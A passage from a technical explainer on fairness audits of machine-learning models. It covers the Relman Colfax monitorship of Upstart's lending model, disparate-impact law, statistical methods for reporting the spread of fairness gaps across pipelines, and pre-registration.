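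The right sample also depends on what the auditor wants to know. To estimate the gap a hospital would get by asking a particular agent for a model, the auditor should run that agent repeatedly with the requests doctors would write. To find how large the gap could be across all defensible pipelines, the auditor also needs to test options that the agent rarely or never chooses.

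## The search for a less discriminatory lending model

US law may treat a lender's choice of model as discrimination if an equally accurate model would have turned away fewer people from a disadvantaged group. From December 2020 to March 2024, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax and two technical partners tested whether such a model existed for Upstart, an online lending platform. Their work is one of the few publicly documented searches for alternatives to a credit model in commercial use.

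### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

US discrimination law covers two kinds of conduct. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, for example by using race as an input to a credit model. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient reason, even if nobody intended the harm. A disparate impact claim has three steps:

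1. The person suing shows that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would serve that need with less harm. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun note in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024) that courts have rarely reached the third step in lending cases. Courts have therefore never settled how well an alternative must perform. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective". In 2013 the federal housing department rejected that phrase and asked only whether the alternative could serve the company's interests.

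### The argument for a duty to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues (*Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2024) argue that model multiplicity makes the third step much more important. If many models predict repayment about equally well, a model with a disparate impact almost always has a less discriminatory alternative. Developers are unlikely to find that alternative by accident, because each choice in the pipeline rules out some models before anyone has measured their effect on different groups. Rejected applicants lack the data and computing power to search for it, while the developer already trains and compares many candidate models.

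Black and colleagues conclude that companies should have to search for alternatives before they use a model in lending, hiring or housing. In court, a company would have to show at step two that it had made a reasonable search. Whether the search was reasonable would depend on cost, established good practice and the severity of the disparity. No court had ruled on such a duty when they wrote.

Some lenders already search thoroughly. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few participants described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the target. Other companies did much less, and participants partly blamed a lack of clear guidance from regulators.

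The claim that a less discriminatory model almost always exists depends on how much worse that model can perform and still count as equally good. Upstart and Relman Colfax could not agree on how much worse was acceptable.

### Searching for alternatives to Upstart's model

Banks and investors that fund loans use Upstart's model to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early. Some of the model's inputs concern education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of such data could penalize graduates of colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed this, but reached an agreement with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let Relman Colfax monitor its model. Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and grouped them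 by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment for colleges where one racial group makes up at least 80% of students.

Relman Colfax published four reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

For the first legal step, the monitor needed to know applicants' race, which lenders generally may not ask about outside the mortgage market, so it used probabilities estimated from surnames and places of residence. An applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted half towards each group. The monitor compared groups' approval rates using a ratio like the one in the four-fifths test, but looked for alternative models if the ratio was below 0.90, rather than 0.80. Only the ratio for Black applicants relative to non-Hispanic white applicants was below 0.90.

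The monitor also found differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but these were too small to trigger a search. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024) says only that the monitor found no pricing disparities.

For the second step, the monitor assumed that predicting default and early repayment was a legitimate business need. For the third, it used an optimization program to try many subsets of the model's input variables. It tuned the hyperparameters, retrained the model and measured both its error and its group disparities. Black and colleagues write that the monitor tried every possible subset, but Relman Colfax mentions only a large number. Even fifty variables would have about a quadrillion subsets. Two of the article's five authors had advised the Legal Defense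 Fund during the monitoring.

An alternative also could not push another group's ratio below 0.90, but small changes above that threshold did not count against it. In an example from the second report, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without the threshold, the slight drop for women could have ruled out this alternative.

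The monitor rejected most candidates because their error rose too much or their ratios did not improve. The table compares Upstart's existing model with the two candidates the monitor examined most closely. Error is given in points on Upstart's own measure, and lower is better.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved more |
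| Every group's ratio at least 0.90 | Not stated | Yes |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from the additional loans, while its partners would have earned less. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which biases the comparison against any alternative. The public reports omit the approval ratios, so outsiders can't tell how many more Black applicants either model would have approved.

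Relman Colfax concluded that it would probably have recommended Model 2 and would not have recommended Model 4. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, almost two years after the agreement. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future models.

### Two tests of equal performance

Upstart measures error by cross-validation. It divides the data into, for example, five parts, trains the model on four, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The monitor calculated that the existing model's average error had a standard error of 10 points, and considered an alternative good enough if its average error was no more than 10 points higher than the existing model's.

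Upstart instead tests both models on the same parts of the data and examines the differences. An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree.

| Part of the data | Error of existing model | Error of alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 995 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,016 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,034 | 4 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,004.8 | 4.8 |
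| Standard error | 10 | 10 | 0.4 |

The alternative passes under the monitor's method because 1,004.8 is below 1,010, but it fails under Upstart's because it is worse on every part and the average difference is 12 times its standard error.

Upstart has the stronger statistical argument. Some parts of the data are harder to predict than others, but they are harder for both models, so this variation gives no reason to think that the alternative will do as well. The monitor's tolerance also shrinks as the number of measurements grows. It was 10 points with five parts, and the monitor estimated that it would be about 5 points with 15. A lender with little data would therefore have to accept a larger loss of accuracy than a lender with a lot, even if their business needs were the same.

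Upstart's method doesn't show whether a difference in performance is large enough to matter, because with enough data even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant. The standard in the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is whether a less harmful practice can "reasonably" meet the business need as well. Relman Colfax warned that lenders who insist on exactly equal performance will rarely adopt an alternative, because developers optimize the existing model for the same measure used in the comparison.

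The evidence on whether a few points matter is mixed. Upstart told the monitor that a new model must typically reduce error by at least one point to justify the cost of an update, which suggests that a loss of 4.8 points would matter to the company. But Model 2 identified defaulters about as well as the existing model did.

The monitor also trained a simplified version of the model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences in error may disappear once the models are used on new loans. But the monitor had used loans up to 2021 to choose the alternative's variables, which may have given it an advantage.

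Some lenders avoid the problem by setting a limit in advance on how much performance they will give up. If they would keep using a model whose performance had dropped by up to 5% since development, they accept the same drop in exchange for a smaller disparity. This ties the limit to a business decision instead of the size of the dataset. Upstart argued that it can't accept such losses because it depends on outside investors who care about accurate predictions.

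The two sides never resolved the dispute, but Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations. It now searches for alternatives when a ratio is below 0.90. When a ratio is below 0.80, it plans to use adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and helps reduce them. Upstart says in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* that its approach makes lending fairer and keeps risk assessment accurate. The monitor did not verify the company's results.

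### What measurements cannot settle

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no court can identify a less discriminatory alternative from measurements alone. Suppose a court measures accuracy on old loans, whose outcomes are known, and group disparities among later applicants. A rule that approves exactly the old borrowers who repaid and every new applicant would show perfect accuracy and no disparity, but it would be useless. A court would reject that rule, but a very flexible model can do much the same thing less obviously by memorizing the data.

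Developers use held-out data to check that a model's results carry over to new cases. By the time of a lawsuit, though, the two sides may between them have seen all the available data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative by its expected future performance. A court would have to judge whether that expectation is reasonable, for example by considering how complex the model is.

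A less discriminatory model may also become apparent only in hindsight. If two models look identical before launch, the lender has to pick one arbitrarily. After a year of applications, the other may turn out to have a smaller disparity, which the lender could not have known. Laufer and colleagues suggest using only the data from before launch to judge whether the lender did something wrong. Using all the data is better for deciding which model the lender should use from now on.

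They also examine two defenses a lender might raise. One is that a model can't be accurate and have equal approval rates because the groups repay at different rates. This is true only of extremely accurate models. In the invented lender's test data, a perfect model would approve 2,000 of the 2,500 people in group A and 200 of the 300 in group B. A model that also approved 40 defaulters in group B would approve 80% of each group and still classify 98.6% of people correctly.

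Laufer and colleagues prove this in general. They measure a model's usefulness as U = TPR − λ × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and λ is the weight given to wrong approvals. If group 1 has the higher repayment rate, a rule with equal approval rates can match the existing model whenever that model's usefulness is at most

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who repaid and defaulted, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' repayment rates. For the invented lender with λ = 1, U* is 0.933, and the lender's model scores 0.533. The proof shows only that different repayment rates do not by themselves rule out equal approval rates. It does not supply a usable model, because it relies on knowing who will repay.

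The other defense is that the search is too difficult. Deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But with full information about the population, a lender could efficiently get as close to the best solution as it liked, which would be enough if the law counts only substantial improvements.

Laufer and colleagues then tried a simple search, training 10,000 versions of each type of model and changing only the training sample or the seed. From up to 100 of these, they picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on evaluation data, then tested it on separate data. For Adult, the table compares the model they picked with the average of the models searched.

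| Model and what varied | Change in gap (points) | Change in usefulness | How often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

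The search made random forests both fairer and more useful. On German Credit, it did not significantly reduce the gap for any model. It picked the model with the smallest gap on test data less than 2% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick from 100 models.

Even a lender that searches honestly may therefore reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues doubt some scholars' suggestion that the law should punish lenders for considering and rejecting such a model.

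### Proving that no alternative exists

A random search that finds no less discriminatory model does not prove that none exists. Gillis and colleagues developed a method that can prove that none exists among linear models, such as logistic regression. It looks for the weights that minimize the largest gap between groups, for example in the share of good borrowers refused. Across all groups combined, the alternative must not refuse a larger share of good borrowers or approve a larger share of defaulters than the lender's model. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy.

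The program divides the possible solutions into groups and discards any group that can't contain a better model than the best one found so far. It also calculates a lower limit on the gap that any linear model could achieve. When the best model's gap equals this limit, no linear model can do better on those data. If the program establishes that no weights meet the performance limits, it has proved that no linear alternative exists. The proof does not cover other types of model, other columns or other applicants.

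Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two types of baseline model and three situations, such as a lender tightening its standards. They report finding a less discriminatory alternative in every audit, and in 14 the program proved that it had found the best one. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, one baseline model's rate of refusing good borrowers differed by 13.9 percentage points between people with short credit files and others. The alternative reduced this gap to 3.3 points, and it also refused slightly fewer good borrowers and approved slightly fewer bad ones.

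These results are biased toward the alternatives, because the program fitted them to the same data it used to measure the gaps, while the baseline models had not seen those data. On German Credit, with about 200 audit records and 56 columns, the alternatives to logistic regression refused at most 2.1% of good borrowers, compared with at least 36% for the baselines. Such a large improvement suggests memorization. The gains held in 15 of the 18 audits on the test data, which are a better guide. For random forests on German Credit, the alternatives approved more defaulters than the baselines did, so Gillis and colleagues conclude that no true linear alternative exists in that case.

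Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall call a related danger "D-hacking". In Laufer and colleagues' summary, reductions in disparity on the training data may not carry over to new applicants, and requiring lenders to report them could encourage manipulation. A lender could try models until one looked fair on the available data, then present it as progress. This can also happen without bad intent, as in the hyperparameter searches whose gains shrank on test data.

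*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for such claims. The test assumes that no alternative exists and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is stronger than sampling error would explain. An alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects.

### US law in December 2026

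Relman Colfax's reports describe the law as it stood before the federal government turned against disparate impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The order can't change the statutes or stop private lawsuits.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule on Regulation B, proposed in November 2025, goes further and takes the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact at all. This weakens the monitor's legal argument for personal loans such as Upstart's, because that argument relied partly on the commentary to the regulation. The Fair Housing Act separately protects mortgages, and the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under it in 2015. Gillis and colleagues note that there was no equivalent Supreme Court decision for the Equal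 Credit Opportunity Act.

States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and that one input, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement requires Earnest to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules for lending, housing and employment that directly address automated decisions. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, an employer's testing of its system for bias, or failure to test it, can count as evidence in a discrimination case.

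### Audit duties in New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that play a substantial part in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must compare a tool's selection rates, or its scoring rates if it gives scores, by sex, race and combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates and does not require a search for alternatives. The audit covers only the tool in use, so it would not show that retraining could move the result across the four-fifths threshold, as happened in Qian's repeated runs.

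The EU AI Act classifies most systems that assess creditworthiness, and those that select job applicants, as high-risk. Their developers must document the main design choices and the reasons for them, examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

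The EU therefore requires more information about the pipeline than New York does, but neither law requires developers to train and test more than one model. A lender could meet the duty to document its choices by explaining why it filled in missing incomes with the median, without measuring how another method would have changed the gap between groups.

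## How the cases compare, and how to report the spread

The table lists the main experiment, or the most informative one, for each kind of choice.

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Models or analyses | Measure | How far it moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data split and seed (Han and colleagues) | Data preparation, ordinary model | 10 per dataset | Demographic parity difference | Standard deviation of 0.3 to 6.0 points, depending on the dataset |
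| Cleaning method (Guha and colleagues) | Dataset, type of model | 26,400 | Equal opportunity, predictive parity | Significantly worse in 212 of 636 comparisons, better in 108 |
| Architecture and training settings (Dooley and colleagues) | Face datasets | 355 runs, then a search | Rank disparity | 0.23 to 0.38 across four architectures on one dataset |
| Order of rounding (Qian and colleagues) | Data, code, seed, hardware | 432, or 16 per technique | Demographic parity difference | Range of 12.6 points for one technique, under 0.1 for another |
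| Training sample (Cooper and colleagues) | Type of model, hyperparameters | 101 per split | Self-consistency | Below 0.7 for about half of COMPAS defendants |
| Numerical configuration (*Same Model, Different People*) | Trained model, records, threshold | 1 model, 5 configurations | Demographic parity difference | 4.2 to 5.7 points |
| Nine pipeline choices (Simson and colleagues) | Task, evaluation | 61,440 | Equalized odds difference | 0 to 100 points |
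| Analysts' methods (Silberzahn and colleagues) | Data, question | 29 | Odds ratio | 0.89 to 2.93 |
| AI model and its instructions (Bertran and colleagues) | Data, quantity to estimate | 4,946, of which 3,303 passed review | Share supporting the hypothesis | 34 points between two sets of instructions on one task, 66 on another |
| Input variables and hyperparameters (Relman Colfax) | Upstart's prediction task | Not published | Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved; figures not published |

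### Why the ranges cannot be ranked

The last column does not show which choices matter most, partly because the same change in decisions moves different measures by different amounts. If the invented lender's model refused five more people in group B who would have repaid, the equal opportunity difference would grow by 2.5 points and the demographic parity difference by 1.7, while the four-fifths ratio would fall by 2.3. Five such refusals in group A, which is much larger, would lower its true positive rate by only a quarter of a point. In *Same Model, Different People*, a single changed decision was enough to move 30 of 90 statistics for the tabular models by more than 0.1 points.

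The range between the highest and lowest result also depends on how many models the researchers trained. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, prove that the expected range never shrinks as results are added, since one more result can widen a range but cannot narrow it. For normally distributed results, the expected range is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation:

| Number of results | Expected range, in standard deviations |
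|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 61,440 | 8.5 |

The technique with the widest range in Qian's study had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so 16 runs should span about 10 points. They spanned 12.6, somewhat more than that, as expected for the largest of 189 ranges. If the results were normally distributed, 61,440 identical reruns would span about 25 points, even though the procedure would be no less stable.

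Comparing more groups also inflates the largest gap between them. Morla's team tested whether language models treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently when only the name changes. In an early draft, they divided the spread across six groups by the difference between two identical runs and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. The expected ratio is 2.25 even when there is no disparity. The same inflation affects any audit that reports the largest gap among many groups, as the insurance study did.

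Comparisons within a study are safer because the data, groups and measure stay the same. In *Same Model, Different People*, for example, a new seed changed more audit verdicts than a change in the arithmetic did.

### Separating pipeline, seed and sampling

Suppose the choice of pipeline contributes a standard deviation of 3 points to a measured gap, the seed 1.5 points and sampling 3 points. If the three are independent, their variances add up:

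√(3² + 1.5² + 3²) = √20.25 = 4.5 points.

An auditor with one finished model can estimate only the sampling part of the spread, by resampling the test set, which gives a standard error of 3 points. For a measured gap of 4 points, the 95% interval would then be about −2 to 10. Including all three sources would widen it to about −5 to 13, the range of gaps that another defensible pipeline might show after a new training run and a test on other people.

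Quadrupling the test data would halve the sampling part of the spread and reduce the total from 4.5 to 3.7 points. Even unlimited test data could not bring the total below 3.4 points, because the pipeline and the seed would still vary.

To measure those two parts, the auditor trains each of many pipelines with several seeds. The variation between seeds within a pipeline gives the seed part. The variation between the pipelines' averages contains the pipeline part plus the seed part divided by the number of seeds. With five seeds, the variance of the averages would be 9 + 2.25/5 = 9.45, and subtracting 0.45 leaves the pipeline part, 9. With few runs, the subtraction can give a negative number, which Morla and colleagues report as zero.

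Treating the seed and the pipeline as independent sources of spread is a simplification. For instance, a new seed changes a neural network's results more than a logistic regression's, so the spread due to the seed depends on the pipeline. The spread due to the pipeline also depends on which options the auditor lists.

The spread from arbitrary choices, relative to sampling uncertainty, differs widely between studies. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), AI agents analyzed survey data on whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Among the 4,392 analyses that passed a review for major errors, the middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. In *Same Model, Different People*, when only the arithmetic changed, fairness gaps and selection ratios moved by at most 9% of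 the width of their sampling intervals.

### Comparing models on the same people

If a test set contains unusually many hard cases from group B, the gap widens for nearly every model tested on it. Much of this shared error cancels when the auditor subtracts one model's gap from another's. A paired interval uses this cancellation. To build one, the auditor draws people from the test set, calculates both models' gaps on that draw, records the difference, and repeats this thousands of times.

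The Mistral employment audit shows how much pairing can narrow an interval. Switching from strict FP32 to FP8 reduced the demographic parity difference by 1.5 points. The FP32 difference had a standard error of about 0.7 points. If FP8's was similar, treating the two as independent would give an interval for the change of −3.4 to +0.4, which includes zero. The paired interval in *Same Model, Different People* was −2.4 to −0.6, which excludes zero.

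Pipelines evaluated on the same test set share its sampling error, so a different test set could raise or lower all their gaps together. Suppose the gaps average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and the tolerance is also 5, so that half the pipelines pass. If another test set raised every gap by 3 points, only about 16% would pass. If it lowered them by 3 points, about 83% would. The share of pipelines within tolerance therefore needs its own sampling interval, however many pipelines the auditor runs.

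### A procedure for reporting the spread

1. Before anyone calculates a gap, the auditor writes down the groups, the fairness measure, the tolerance, the admissible options for each choice and the lowest acceptable performance. Simson's insurance study had no such floor.
2. If the full grid is too expensive, the auditor draws pipelines from it at random. With 200 pipelines, the share within tolerance has a standard error of at most 3.5 points from this draw. Even 59 pipelines have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 5% of the grid.
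3. The auditor tunes each pipeline on validation data, since Schelter and colleagues found that tuning often reduced the variation in fairness, and then trains it with several seeds.
4. The auditor tests all the models on the same people, whose records played no part in tuning or in applying the performance floor.
5. The report gives the median gap, the middle 90% of gaps, the share of pipelines within tolerance and the position of the deployed model.
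6. It names the choices that move the gap most and says in which direction. Functional analysis of variance can find them, but average gaps for each option are easier to read.
7. It gives the self-consistency of individual decisions for each group. If unstable cases go to human reviewers, it also counts the correct predictions sent to them unnecessarily and the wrong ones that never reached them. Banerjee and colleagues call these audit cost and audit risk.

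Repeating training with different seeds is easy to overlook. In an earlier survey by members of Qian's team, 83.8% of researchers and practitioners did not know, or were not sure, that software alone can make identical training runs produce different results. Ganesh and colleagues cite a study of clinical texts by Amir and colleagues, in which fairness methods produced no significant improvement after the researchers accounted for this kind of variation.

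For the position of the deployed model, an auditor can adapt the m-value proposed by Miao and colleagues. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that pass review, then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t).

A small m-value means that few acceptable analyses give a result that extreme. When Miao's team compared the human researchers' results on immigration with the agents' analyses, 13.5% of the human results had an m-value below 0.05. The share was 40% among statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. The team takes this as a sign of selective reporting, but part of the difference may arise because about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried.

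In a fairness audit, an honest search for a less discriminatory model should also produce an unusually small gap. The m-value can't distinguish such a search from a lucky or dishonest selection, but testing the model on new applicants can show whether the gap stays small.

### A specimen report

This is how the invented lender's audit might look. A positive gap means that group A has the higher true positive rate.

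| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Test data | 2,800 past borrowers, 300 of them in group B |
| Measure and tolerance | Equal opportunity difference of at most 5 points |
| Admissible choices | Blank incomes (4 options), job encoding (3), years of loans (3), age as number or bands (2), zip code in or out (2), very high incomes kept or capped (2), type of model (3), tuning target (3) |
| Size of the grid | 2,592 pipelines |
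| Threshold | Approves 70% of the validation data |
| Performance floor | Validation accuracy within 1 point of the best pipeline |
| Models trained | 200 random pipelines with 5 seeds each; 164 pipelines met the floor |
| Deployed model | Gap of 4.0 points (95% sampling interval −2 to 10) |
| Deployed pipeline, five seeds | 2.5 to 6.0 points |
| All pipelines above the floor | Median gap 5.0 points; middle 90% from −0.5 to 10.5 |
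| Pipelines within tolerance | 49% on these borrowers; 3% to 90% after resampling the borrowers |
| Most important choice | Dropping records with a blank income widens the gap by 4.4 points compared with the other options (paired interval 2.9 to 5.9) |
| Individual decisions | Two random models disagree about 9% of borrowers; self-consistency is below 0.75 for 14% of group A and 19% of group B |

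The deployed model passes the fairness check on these borrowers, and its gap is not unusual, since more than a third of the models have one at least as small. But 200 repaid loans in group B are too few to show whether it would pass on future applicants, or how many of the other pipelines would. The lender should not drop incomplete records, though, because the paired comparison shows that doing so widens the gap whichever borrowers are in the test set.

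The computing cost is small for a table of loans. If tuning tries 20 settings per pipeline, the audit needs 4,000 training runs for tuning and 1,000 for the seeds. At 30 seconds each, these runs would take 42 hours on one processor core and cost about $2, assuming 5 cents per core-hour. The full grid would take 540 hours and cost $27, so this lender would not need to sample. Staff time for writing and checking the options would probably cost far more.

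Large neural networks take much longer to train. Qian and colleagues spent 7,117 hours training 432 models, or 16.5 hours per model. At that rate, training 1,000 models without any tuning would take 16,500 hours. This would cost about $57,000 at $3.49 an hour, the rental price of an H100 GPU in *Same Model, Different People*, although newer hardware would shorten the runs.

Simson and colleagues suggest versions that need less computation for such cases. A developer can keep one trained model and vary only the evaluation, or run a small part of the grid. They also see value in simply listing the choices and their alternatives. Whatever the scale of the analysis, they recommend publishing the complete results and warn against simply picking the pipeline with the best fairness score.

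### Which pipelines count as reasonable

The result depends on the list of admissible options, and experts disagree about what belongs on it. In Miao's study, reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields checked 40 of the agents' analyses for major errors. Each analysis had three reviewers, and at least two of them accepted it in 31 of the 40 cases. But agreement between pairs of reviewers averaged only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

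An option clearly does not belong on the list if it breaks the law, leaks test data into training or falls below the performance floor. For the rest, the auditor can ask whether a subject expert would defend the option without knowing how it affects the gap. Dropping incomplete records may pass that test if blanks are rare and unrelated to who the applicants are, but not if one group leaves the field blank far more often.

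Even a list of sound options can mislead if it contains near-duplicates. Suppose pipelines that drop incomplete records fail the audit, while those that fill in missing values with the median pass, so half the pipelines pass. If the lender adds the mean and the most common value as options, and both behave like the median, three-quarters pass even though the system hasn't changed. The auditor can avoid this by giving "drop" and "fill in" equal weight, or by reporting results for each separately.

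The company under audit should not control the list of options, because the list can change the verdict. In its protocol for testing numerical settings, *Same Model, Different People* gives this task to the auditor or a published standard. For a whole pipeline, the auditor will usually need the developer's help, since few outsiders know why a field is blank. The developer could propose options and explain them, the auditor could add or remove some, and people affected by the system could object to any of them. If they can't agree on an option, the report can give the results with and without it. Often the verdict will be the same either way.

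### The case for auditing only the deployed model

The lender's current treatment of applicants should be judged by the model it deployed, because the other 999 weren't used to decide anyone's loan. If the deployed model has a large gap, the lender can't excuse it by showing that other pipelines have smaller gaps or that the average is zero. Smaller gaps at similar performance strengthen the case against the lender, because they suggest that it had an alternative.

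Other questions need more than one model:

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does the system in use treat the groups unequally? | The deployed model's gap, with a sampling interval |
| Will the gap stay the same after routine retraining? | The same pipeline with new seeds and new training data |
| Will it stay the same on other hardware or software? | The deployed model under each configuration, as in the audit stability protocol |
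| Could the lender have used a fairer model? | Admissible pipelines, compared in pairs and then on new data |
| Did the developer select a flattering result? | The reported gap's position among the admissible pipelines, and the plan made beforehand |
| Does a person's result depend on an arbitrary choice? | Self-consistency across models |

An audit of the deployed model also no longer applies once the model changes. A company that retrains every night would have a new model the day after the audit. It could audit each version, but it would need to know how much the results usually vary between seeds to tell chance variation from a real change in how the system treats people.

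If an auditor can afford only one kind of audit, the deployed model should come first.

### Pre-registration

Researchers who pre-register a study record their plan, with a time stamp, before they carry it out, so readers can see which parts of the analysis came later. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts this practice, common in medicine and psychology, to machine learning because developers can also choose a problem that suits their method. One of its examples is predicting how often people will share a social media post. Predicting whether a post will get at least ten shares gives an accuracy near 100%, since few posts do, but predicting the exact number explains only about 35% of the variation.

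Their template has two stages. Before training, the developer states the outcome to predict, the input columns, the data split, how missing values will be handled, the performance measures and the baselines. Before this stage, the developer may check the data for blanks and coding errors, but not examine how the columns relate to the outcome. After tuning, and before opening the test data, the developer records the final model, its seed and hyperparameters, any earlier access to the test data and any departures from the plan. A fairness audit would add the groups, the tolerance, the admissible options and the performance floor to the first stage.

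Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the template to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had trouble committing to a method for missing values. One registered a plan to fill them in with the mean, later came to prefer the most common value, but kept to the plan. When the researchers asked the students what they would do about a disappointing test result, three described steps that would reuse the test data, which is a form of leakage.

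A plan can allow changes. Morla's team changed its rule for choosing which results to include in the correction for multiple tests after noticing that the original rule counted some data twice. Four results were significant under the new rule and six under the old one, and the paper reports both numbers. *Same Model, Different People* labels each analysis as planned before all runs, planned before a later set of runs, or added afterwards.

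Pre-registration matters most when the developer has a stake in the result. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model picked to suit its developer can look ordinary, and recommends pre-registration as one of several safeguards. A time stamp shows when someone filed a plan, but not whether they had already seen the results, and a lender has usually worked with its old loan records for years. The auditor can address this by keeping some records that the lender has never seen, or by registering the plan now and testing the models on loans made later.
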